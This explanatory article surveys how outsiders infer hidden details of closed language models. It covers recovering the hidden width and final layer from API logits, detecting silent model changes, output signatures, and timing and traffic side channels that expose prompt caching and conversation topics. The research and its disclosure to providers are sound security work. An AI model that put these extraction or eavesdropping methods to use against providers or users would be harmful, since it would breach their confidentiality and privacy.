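# What safety documents and API behaviour reveal about the hidden internals of AI models

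## What developers keep secret about their models, and why

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets these by training, in which the program makes predictions on a vast collection of text and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve them. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have let anyone download theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send text to the model and get text back.

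Outsiders can learn some of what developers keep secret about their models. The answers an API returns depend on the system behind it, so a patient observer can use them to infer things about that system. Developers also publish safety reports, and they can hardly explain how they tested a model without describing some of what they built. How much outsiders can learn this way, and whether it matters, depends on what the developers are hiding.

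### One request, from text to answer

When a customer's program sends a question, the provider's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Customers can follow this step fairly well, since OpenAI, for example, lets them count the tokens in a request. They may not know whether the provider has added its own text before theirs. Providers of chat products usually add instructions about tone, the date and what to refuse, and the model processes these and the customer's question as one sequence.

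In the next stage, which users cannot see, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists with its own weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The length of each list is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and the number of layers is its depth. Width, depth and the inner workings of the layers make up the architecture. Nearly all language models share one general design, the transformer, so a developer who hides the architecture is mostly hiding measurements and refinements. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives widths from 4,096 to 8,192 for Meta's LLaMA models, whose weights are available.

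Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, set out the last steps. Out of the final layer comes a single list of numbers, *h*. The model multiplies it by one more table of weights, *W*, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is the logits, ℓ = *Wh*: one raw score for each token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

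p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

so that in a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole process again for the next one.

Customers see the tokens that were picked. Some APIs also return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the values that softmax produces) for the few most likely candidates, so customers can see how close the alternatives were. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned the full list of logits. For GPT-4, that list would have about 100,000 entries, one for each token in its vocabulary.

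Many newer models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, generating it token by token as they do the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that these reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, though they take up space in the model's context and the customer pays for them. Customers can therefore tell from the bill how long the reasoning was, but not what it contained. Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning or no text, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's program cannot read this copy, but passes it back unchanged in a longer conversation.

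### What stays inside the company

Providers keep the weights, the architecture, the raw reasoning and often the added instructions to themselves. They also keep secret the training data, the training methods and the compute, meaning the amount of calculation that training took and the hardware it ran on.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, that OpenAI had trained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and that the company had then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. The report gave no further details about architecture, size, hardware, compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". This caused a stir because OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised openness. Google also withheld details that year in its report on PaLM 2, a rival model.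 Carlini and colleagues quote its statement that details of size and architecture are "withheld from external publication".

OpenAI used a graph in the GPT-4 report to show that it could predict a large model's performance before training it. It fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and L is the model's prediction error, to small models that had used far less compute. The curve matched GPT-4's final result almost exactly. OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which lets readers check the prediction without learning how much compute the company used.

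Other developers also keep much about their models secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. Six of them (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

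The fall in the average somewhat overstates the change, because the team rewrote its questions in 2025 and made several of them harder. But some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4 gives two largely unrelated reasons for secrecy, competition and safety. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and a rival who knows the recipe saves much of the cost of finding it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the main reason was to keep competitors from replicating OpenAI's work quickly. He expected safety to become a reason for limiting information later, as models grew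 more capable. That week he also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", as Mollman (2023) reports in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*.

"Safety" also covers two different worries. Carlini and colleagues take it to mean that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Sutskever meant proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who would use them. He expected that such models would at some point make it quite easy to do great harm, and concluded that releasing them openly made no sense.

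Developers have both commercial and safety reasons to keep an efficient training method secret, since competitors and hostile groups could both profit from it. Knowing whether a developer had the right to use the books it trained on would not help anyone build a dangerous model, but it matters a good deal in court. Mollman suggested legal liability as a further motive for secrecy, noting that Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its data. That was speculation, but it has become more plausible since Anthropic settled a copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion.

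Companies that give their weights away offer a rough test of the proliferation argument. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released the weights of their flagship models, so fear that others might get hold of those models can hardly explain their silence about the rest. Yet they averaged only 30 out of 100 in the scoring by Wan and colleagues, below the average for all 13 companies. Commercial and legal motives look like the better explanation. (The test isn't airtight. A training recipe might help somebody build a stronger successor, which the released weights alone would not.)

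Companies also give mixed motives for hiding a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model with hidden reasoning, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) argues that the reasoning is useful evidence only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI must not train it to look polite or compliant, and that OpenAI does not want to show customers text without that training. Monitoring is therefore a reason to leave the reasoning untrained, but OpenAI could do that and still publish it. The case for hiding it rests on OpenAI's unwillingness to show customers untrained text, and on competition. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* presents summaries of the reasoning as a way of "preventing misuse".

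### The case against secrecy

The education writer Stephen Downes argued in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that the GPT-4 report discloses so little that nobody outside OpenAI can really know whether the model is honest, reliable or safe, or whether the company obtained its training data legally.

Outsiders can check some safety claims without knowing a model's internals. Anyone with an account can test whether a model gives bad medical advice, for example, without knowing how many layers it has. But questioning a model can't settle everything about a safety claim, and the most important thing it leaves open is whether the developer trained the model on the test. If the evaluation questions were also in the training data, a good score may reflect memory and be a poor guide to how the model will handle anything new. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench,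 a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training set, and it dropped that test from its results. OpenAI could find the overlap because it had the training data, but an outsider would have had to take the score on trust.

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses such overlap. Developers publish many evaluations, but often with too little detail about the method for others to repeat them, and only some give independent testers access before release. The model behind the API today may also differ from the one the developer tested. Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers can detect unannounced changes from details that leak through an API, and would rather providers treat such leaks as a feature than close them.

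The objection is strong for facts about data, test methods and versions, but weak for most of the architecture. OpenAI partly conceded the objection in 2023, when it committed to independent auditing and said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### What an outsider can gain

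Someone studying a closed model from outside may learn a fact about it, extract part of it, or copy its abilities, and these outcomes have very different consequences.

Developers keep some facts about their models secret, such as the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. Knowing a model's hidden dimension may help someone estimate its total size, but it isn't enough to run the model.

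For less than $20, the team recovered actual weights from the same two models. These weights form the final table *W*, which was recovered up to a mathematical ambiguity that no amount of querying removes. This table is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, *W* has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2 percent of the total.

Developers can transfer abilities from one model to another without access to the first model's weights. In distillation, they train one model on another's outputs. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained small Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. Someone who distils a closed model may still have no idea how many layers it has, but they may end up with a useful system, which is what matters for proliferation.

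Model stealing is the attempt to learn a model's weights or copy its behaviour by sending it queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts these attempts by aim. The aim may be accuracy, meaning a copy that does the task well, or fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same outputs as the original, including the wrong ones. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy Ô and the original O agree on every possible input x, so that Ô(x) = O(x).

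Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the original model makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 90 pictures out of 100 correctly. A copy that gets 95 right is more accurate, but it must disagree with the original on at least five pictures. A copy that repeats all 100 labels, errors included, has perfect fidelity but gets only 90 right. A thief who wants to save the cost of training will prefer the more accurate copy. The exact copy is better suited to what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies the copy at leisure to find inputs that will also fool the original, or to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

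Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot recover its exact weights. In the simple networks that Jagielski and colleagues studied, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out, or reordering the units, leaves the outputs unchanged. Queries can therefore at best narrow the search to a set of networks that behave identically, and in the worst case even that is impractical. The researchers constructed networks whose unusual behaviour occurs only in a tiny region of the input space. For one just 30 units wide and two layers deep, with inputs that take 256 values each, finding that region takes on the order of 256^10 queries, more than a trillion trillion. Those networks are contrived, and the researchers did recover the weights of ordinary two-layer networks, up to the changes that leave behaviour the same.

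Carlini and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier high-fidelity methods fail on language models. The models take tokens as input, but the methods need numbers that they can vary by tiny amounts. The models' layers also contain components that the methods cannot handle, the models are orders of magnitude larger, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision. The method that Carlini and colleagues developed overcame these obstacles only for the last layer.

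## What output probabilities reveal about a model's architecture

A language model computes its scores for the next token, ℓ = *Wh*, by multiplying a vector *h* by a matrix *W*. The scores can't all vary independently, because *h* is much shorter than the list of scores. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, *h* has 4,096 numbers and there are 32,000 scores. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can therefore work out the length of *h*, which is the model's width. In early 2024, two teams of researchers showed that this could be done through commercial APIs, in some cases for a dollar or two.

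### Why the scores give away the width

Take a toy model with four tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden dimension of two. Suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). For one prompt the network arrives at *h* = (1, 0), and the logits come out as (1, 0, 1, 2). For another it arrives at (0, 1), and the logits are (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt gives (2, 3, 5, 1). That looks like new information, but it is only twice the first list plus three times the second:

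2 × (1, 0, 1, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, 1).

This happens because the third prompt led to *h* = (2, 3), and multiplying by *W* preserves sums and multiples. Every possible *h* is a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every possible output is a combination of the first two outputs. In this model the third score always equals the sum of the first two, so lists such as (1, 1, 1, 1) can never appear.

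An observer who sees only the logits knows neither *W* nor *h*, but can still count. Four scores could vary in four independent ways. These vary in two, so the width is two. Mathematicians call this count the rank. Carlini and colleagues give the general rule: if *Q* is a table with one output in each column, and *d* is the width, then

rank(*Q*) ≤ *d*,

and the two are equal once the prompts are varied enough, provided *W* has no redundant columns. Too few prompts give too low a count. With LLaMA, 4,096 sufficiently different outputs pin down the whole space, and the 4,097th adds nothing. The argument needs a vocabulary larger than the width, which is the normal case for language models.

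APIs report log-probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference. Taking the logarithm of softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a given output, so the gaps between tokens don't change. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the limit on dimensions also applies to the probabilities. They credit the limit itself to a 2018 paper, which called it the softmax bottleneck.

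Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no output is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers instead use a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in a set of outputs by how much the outputs vary along each. Real directions give large values and rounding errors give tiny ones, so counting the values before the sharp drop gives the width. Carlini and colleagues checked this on six open models whose widths are public. For five, the drop came within one place of the true width. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 but measured 757, and the team found that the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

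### Two measurements of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the commercial APIs available then. With OpenAI's permission, they tried it on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
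|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The team also recovered the last layer, *W*, of ada and babbage. After they aligned their copy with the original, the typical error was below 0.0007 per weight. For comparison, random starting weights were off by about 0.02 on the open models.

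The researchers published the first three widths because OpenAI had since retired those models, but withheld the two GPT-3.5-turbo widths at the company's request. To protect the weights, they did not extract the last layers of babbage-002 and both GPT-3.5-turbo models. They afterwards deleted all the data from the attack.

Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California were meanwhile working on the same idea. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5-turbo and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated that the true width was 4,096, partly because designers tend to choose powers of two, and 4,096 is 2^12. The other reason was that faulty outputs can only raise the measured width, because a corrupted list of scores will usually fall outside the model's real space and look like an extra dimension. If 504 of the outputs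 had been faulty, a width of 4,096 would have measured as 4,600.

Neither reason for choosing 4,096 is strong. Two of the four LLaMA widths, 5,120 and 6,656, are not powers of two, and neither is the 1,536 that Carlini and colleagues found for OpenAI's babbage-002. The second reason requires roughly one output in twelve to have been faulty, and the main evidence of such faults is the odd result they are supposed to explain. On small open models with known widths, the same calculation gave exactly the right width. So 4,650 is a reasonable upper limit, but narrowing the width to 4,096 is a guess.

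Finlayson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096, and from this they suggested that it had about 7 billion weights, as most known transformers of that width do. Models of the same width can have different numbers of layers, and so different sizes, but the researchers argue that models with unusual proportions often perform worse, so OpenAI probably kept to the usual ones. They add that the total could be much higher if GPT-3.5-turbo was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights.

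Carlini's team and OpenAI know the exact widths of two sibling versions, but neither has published them. OpenAI's request for secrecy had less effect than it might have because Finlayson and colleagues published their range the same month. Carlini and colleagues cite this coincidence to defend publishing the method, arguing that if two groups found the flaw independently, malicious groups probably would too.

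### How little came out

The last layer holds about 2 percent of the weights in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, and its share shrinks as models grow. In the 65-billion-weight version, the layer has 32,000 rows of 8,192 weights, or 262 million weights, about 0.4 percent of the total.

Even that small part can't be recovered exactly, because different weights can give the same outputs, as in the simple networks that Jagielski and colleagues studied. The outputs stay the same if *W* is multiplied by another table *G* and *h* is multiplied by the inverse of *G*. For a model of width 4,096, *G* has nearly 17 million entries, and the method determines none of them.

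The method also works only on the last layer. The rank argument depends on *Wh* preserving sums and multiples, and the earlier layers contain steps that do not. For example, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0. These results add up to 1, but the step turns the sum of the original numbers, 0, into 0. Carlini and colleagues write that a single step of this kind would break the attack, and they doubt that any direct extension could extract a whole model.

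Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering the layer, though the weights might help with some later attack. They left open whether any of this adds to the danger from distillation. It probably adds little, because 2 percent of a model can't be run on its own, and a competitor who learns that a rival's model has a hidden dimension of 2,048 still needs the data, the training method and the money.

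### How the providers responded

Both teams had to reconstruct the full lists of logits from the little that the APIs returned. They did this by combining two API options, log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. Carlini and colleagues say the attack worked only because a few providers offered logit bias. Anthropic never offered it, so its models were not exposed to the attack.

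In December 2023, the team warned every provider it knew to be vulnerable, then waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its API, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out soon afterwards. Both companies restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

More thorough defences can make an API less useful to customers. Removing logit bias altogether would work, according to Finlayson and colleagues, but programmers use it to block unwanted words and steer what a model writes. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to everyone. A developer could also eliminate the bottleneck, but only by training a new model. Carlini and colleagues tried a decoy instead. They attached spurious extra dimensions to GPT-2 Small, which made a model 768 wide look 1,024 wide without materially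 changing its predictions.

Since then the leading models have largely stopped returning log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, still listed both options in November 2026, with log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, but warned that support differs between models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. They can't do that with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models in that guide, though they can with cheaper ones such as GPT-6 Luna. Even with reasoning off, the option has been unreliable. Programmers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, reported server errors from several GPT-5 models when they asked for more than one candidate token.

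Google has also stopped returning log probabilities from its Gemini 3 models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision and was told it was intended. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers complained that the feature had suddenly stopped working, and one had lost it on Gemini 2.5 as well.

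Researchers who need log-probabilities have to rely on older or open models. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that, for one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned usable log-probabilities, while the other closed services tried refused the request or returned nothing usable. Availability was somewhat better on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues surveyed it in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23 percent) returned log-probabilities, where an endpoint is a particular model at a particular provider. These included every available xAI model and many open models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

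There is little evidence that these restrictions are a delayed reaction to the 2024 attack. A contributor to another OpenAI forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says log-probabilities have been missing since o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. According to its guide, OpenAI also bars temperature and top_p, two ordinary settings for randomness, in the same circumstances, although neither reveals a model's width. Providers have other reasons for caution, since log-probabilities make distillation easier and can help outsiders reconstruct a hidden prompt. Google gave no reason in its forum reply.

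### Using the numbers to check on providers

Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers had left the leak open, because customers could use it to find out what they are being sold. In the toy model, the rule that the third score equals the sum of the first two depends only on *W*. If the provider rewrites its hidden instructions, the same question will produce a different *h* and different scores, but the scores will still follow the rule. If the provider retrains the whole model, *W* changes and the rule no longer holds. A customer who tracks both the scores and the rule can tell a full retraining from a new hidden prompt or a partial update.

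Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy fitted only that copy's space, and not those of the copies saved just before and after it. The same check could expose a company that breaches a licence by passing off someone else's open model as its own, although the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

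The team weighs these benefits against a harm it considers small, since knowing the width does not let a competitor rebuild the last layer or improve its own model. That seems right, but the argument for leaving the leak open is incomplete because customers can detect changes without the leak.

Chauvin and colleagues needed only the log-probabilities of the likeliest few tokens after a one-letter prompt, with no logit bias and no reconstruction of the full list. The difficulty is noise. Identical requests to the same model return slightly different numbers, because the machine processes them together with other customers' requests and because successive requests may land on different hardware. So the team compares averages over two periods:

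*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a_i* − *b_i*|,

where *a_i* and *b_i* are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and the later period, and *n* is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.2 to −0.3 and another's from −2.0 to −1.7, *S* is 0.2. To judge whether that is more than noise, they shuffle the measurements between the two periods many times and see how often chance alone produces an *S* as large.

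They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, some of them barely altered. *S* was higher for a comparison with an altered copy than for a comparison between two runs of the same model about 91 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent for repeated quizzes in abstract algebra, a difference within the margin of error, and 67 percent for a method that compares the text of answers. The new method was much cheaper. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $332 for quizzes and $146 for comparing text. The new method was also much better in most of the tests at catching very small changes, down to a single step of further training.

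The low price let the team watch 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. It flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, which also made up most of the endpoints. Another was in xAI's Grok 4. It found none across 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API, though GPT-4o changed at least once on Microsoft's Azure.

These are suspicions, since nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. When the team asked four providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

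The interests of provider and customer are easier to reconcile than Finlayson and colleagues suggest. A provider can block the combination of options that exposes *W* and still return a handful of log-probabilities, which is enough for customers to notice that something has changed. Customers can't tell as precisely what changed, but they can investigate further once they notice a change. Withdrawing log-probabilities from the strongest models does more damage, because customers then also lose this way of noticing changes. OpenAI has also deprecated system_fingerprint, an identifier it used to return with each answer so that programmers could notice changes in the system behind the API.

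Text alone still provides some evidence. *KBF* (2026) stores a model's answers to fill-in-the-blank questions about numbers and later tests whether the API's answers still match. It aims to detect when a provider has substituted one model for another, a much bigger change than one step of training.

### Signatures in the output

Proving that a particular model produced a particular output is harder than noticing a change. Scores that fit the flat space created by *W* don't prove it, because anyone who has worked out the space can invent such scores. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test based on a detail of how models are built.

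Nearly all language models rescale *h* to a fixed length just before the final multiplication. If that length is 1 in the toy model, the two entries of *h* must satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 1, so *h* lies on a circle. The model can still produce *h* = (0.6, 0.8), with logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4), but not *h* = (2, 3), so the logits (2, 3, 5, 1) are now impossible even though the third is still the sum of the first two. *W* stretches the circle into an ellipse. In a real model, the corresponding shape is an ellipsoid with thousands of dimensions, and its exact shape differs from model to model.

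The researchers compared outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with each model's ellipse. Every output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished OLMo 2 from the last copy saved before it.

A forger would first have to find the ellipse, which takes far more data than finding the width because the number of outputs needed grows with the square of the width. Finlayson and colleagues use their earlier upper limit of 4,650 for GPT-3.5-turbo's width to estimate that a forger would need 10.8 million outputs, which would have cost over $150,000 at September 2025 prices. Fitting an ellipse to those outputs is harder still, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. They project that this would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion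 weights, but they extrapolated from widths of 256 and below and advise readers to treat the figure with caution.

They suggest using this to settle disputes. Suppose the law required each provider to deposit its ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse. The provider would not have to show anyone the rest of the model.

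The scheme has several weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Finding an ellipse is expensive, but not infeasible in the way that breaking a good cipher is, and someone may discover a shortcut. Each signature covers a single token, so a forger could splice genuine pieces into a conversation that never took place. A provider can erase its signature by altering the outputs or the weights. The check is also hard to run in practice, because it needs log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at each step. OpenAI's API returns at most 20, and a user who has saved an ordinary chat has none. When the paper appeared, its authors believed OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, overlooking xAI. OpenAI's strongest models have since stopped returning them.

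## What timing, speed and price reveal

Even when a provider returns no log-probabilities, customers can time its responses and see its prices, and other people on the network can observe the encrypted traffic. Timing has exposed how providers run their models and what some users were asking about, and analysts use speed and price to estimate how big the models are. This information is less exact than the model widths that researchers recovered from logits.

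### Why some answers arrive faster

Response time depends on what the text contains because providers cut costs with shortcuts that save work on some texts and not on others. If a provider ran its model in the simplest way, every token would take about the same time.

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse computation from an earlier request. A chat model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. When two prompts begin with the same long instructions, the provider can store the results for those instructions and reuse them, so the second answer starts sooner. The prompts must match from the first token, so the stored results can't be reused if the second prompt has an extra word at the front.

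*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes far less time than writing the tokens one by one. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, then starts again from there. If the large model accepts all of a four-token draft, the four tokens arrive almost at once, but a draft rejected at its first token saves no time. Predictable text, such as a list of numbers in order, therefore tends to arrive in bursts, while less predictable text arrives more slowly.

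Carlini and Nasr compared how fast successive versions of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests, and detected OpenAI adopting shortcuts of this kind. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. The GPT-4 Turbo previews of November 2023 and January 2024 were about 10 percent faster on easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. The researchers could not tell which method OpenAI was using, since several would produce the same pattern.

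A timing profile of GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly stopped working, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. So timing can alert customers to a change, though much more crudely than log-probabilities can.

### Stored prompts

Few providers in 2024 said whether they stored prompts, or whether one customer's stored prompt could speed up another customer's request. To find out, Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford timed two kinds of request in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). Some repeated the beginning of a text that the provider had just received, and others contained new random text that the provider could not have stored. If the provider stores nothing, response times for both kinds should have the same distribution.

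The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and measured the largest gap between the two sets:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*_repeated(*t*) − *F*_fresh(*t*)],

where *F*(*t*) is the share of requests that the provider answered within time *t*. If it answered 80 percent of the repeated requests within 0.3 seconds but only 30 percent of the fresh ones, the gap at that point is 0.5. The team reported caching only where chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million tries. They then ran the test again with two separate accounts, to see whether customers shared a store.

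Eight of 17 providers stored prompts. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model used a store shared by all customers, so one customer could in principle have checked whether another had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning.

That only works for text the snooper can already guess. The researchers tried to reconstruct unknown prompts token by token but failed because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra stored token. Each attempt also stored their own guess, which spoiled the next measurement.

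The audit's positive findings seem trustworthy. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, it found that users within one organisation shared a store but separate organisations did not, which matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation. But the audit can miss a provider that stores prompts. The team found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, although DeepSeek openly stores prompts and tells customers when it has reused one. At least 9 of the 17 providers therefore stored prompts.

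One of the models with a shared store was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that software can use to search for similar texts. Most are built either as decoders, in which each token draws only on earlier tokens, or as encoders, in which each token draws on the whole text. In an encoder, a new ending changes the results for the beginning, so stored results can't be reused. The timing evidence of a shared store therefore indicates that text-embedding-3-small is a decoder.

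OpenAI's model was faster on texts that shared a beginning but had different endings. From this, Gu and colleagues concluded that the model was a decoder, assuming it was a transformer. They ruled out that OpenAI was returning a stored answer, because the list of numbers the model returned changed with the ending. OpenAI had never published that the model was a decoder, so this was a leak of proprietary information, but it is a single yes-or-no fact and a competitor could not build much with it.

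The team told the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as separating the stores of different organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. Giving each user a separate store solves the privacy problem and should keep most of the speed gain, since different users rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. It doesn't hide the architecture, because a customer can run that test using only their own store. To hide it, a provider would have to stop storing prompts or delay the fast answers, and customers would lose the speed gain either way.

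### What an eavesdropper can learn

Chat services encrypt and send each piece of an answer as the model writes it. The encryption hides the words but not their length, because each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a fixed amount. An internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size of every piece and the pauses between them.

In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether traffic alone can reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 phrasings of the question, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the traffic, and tested them on phrasings the classifiers had not seen. They scored each classifier by how well it ranked the target conversations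 above the rest, with 100 percent for a perfect ranking.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The topic was harder to identify with Google's Gemini models, where the best scores were 82 to 84 percent, and harder still with Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78 percent. Google sends many tokens in each piece, which blurs the pattern and may partly explain the lower scores. But Alibaba's Qwen models also group their tokens, about four at a time, and the best classifier still scored 99 percent on them.

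Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, describes a mass surveillance scenario in which someone monitors 10,000 conversations, one of which is about the forbidden topic. McDonald and Bar Or calculate that, for 17 models, this person could catch 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms.

Both accounts say this is a projection, and the data can't really support it. A classifier that catches 20 percent of the targets finds one target for every 50,000 other conversations. A single false alarm among those 50,000 would make half of its flags wrong. The researchers had only 11,716 background questions for each model, too few to measure an error rate that low. They also tested only one topic, and used single questions instead of long conversations.

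Some of the study's limits suggest that it may understate what an eavesdropper could learn. The classifiers improved with more data, and a long conversation would give an eavesdropper more data than one answer. The study is strong evidence that traffic reveals the topic, but much weaker evidence that a government could search millions of conversations without being overwhelmed by false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to act or never answered. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds filler text of random length to each piece of a response. In a test on Microsoft's service, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk, but 92.9 percent is well above what the Gemini models scored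 without the fix. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack, which is only mildly reassuring because someone who only intercepts traffic leaves no trace with the provider.

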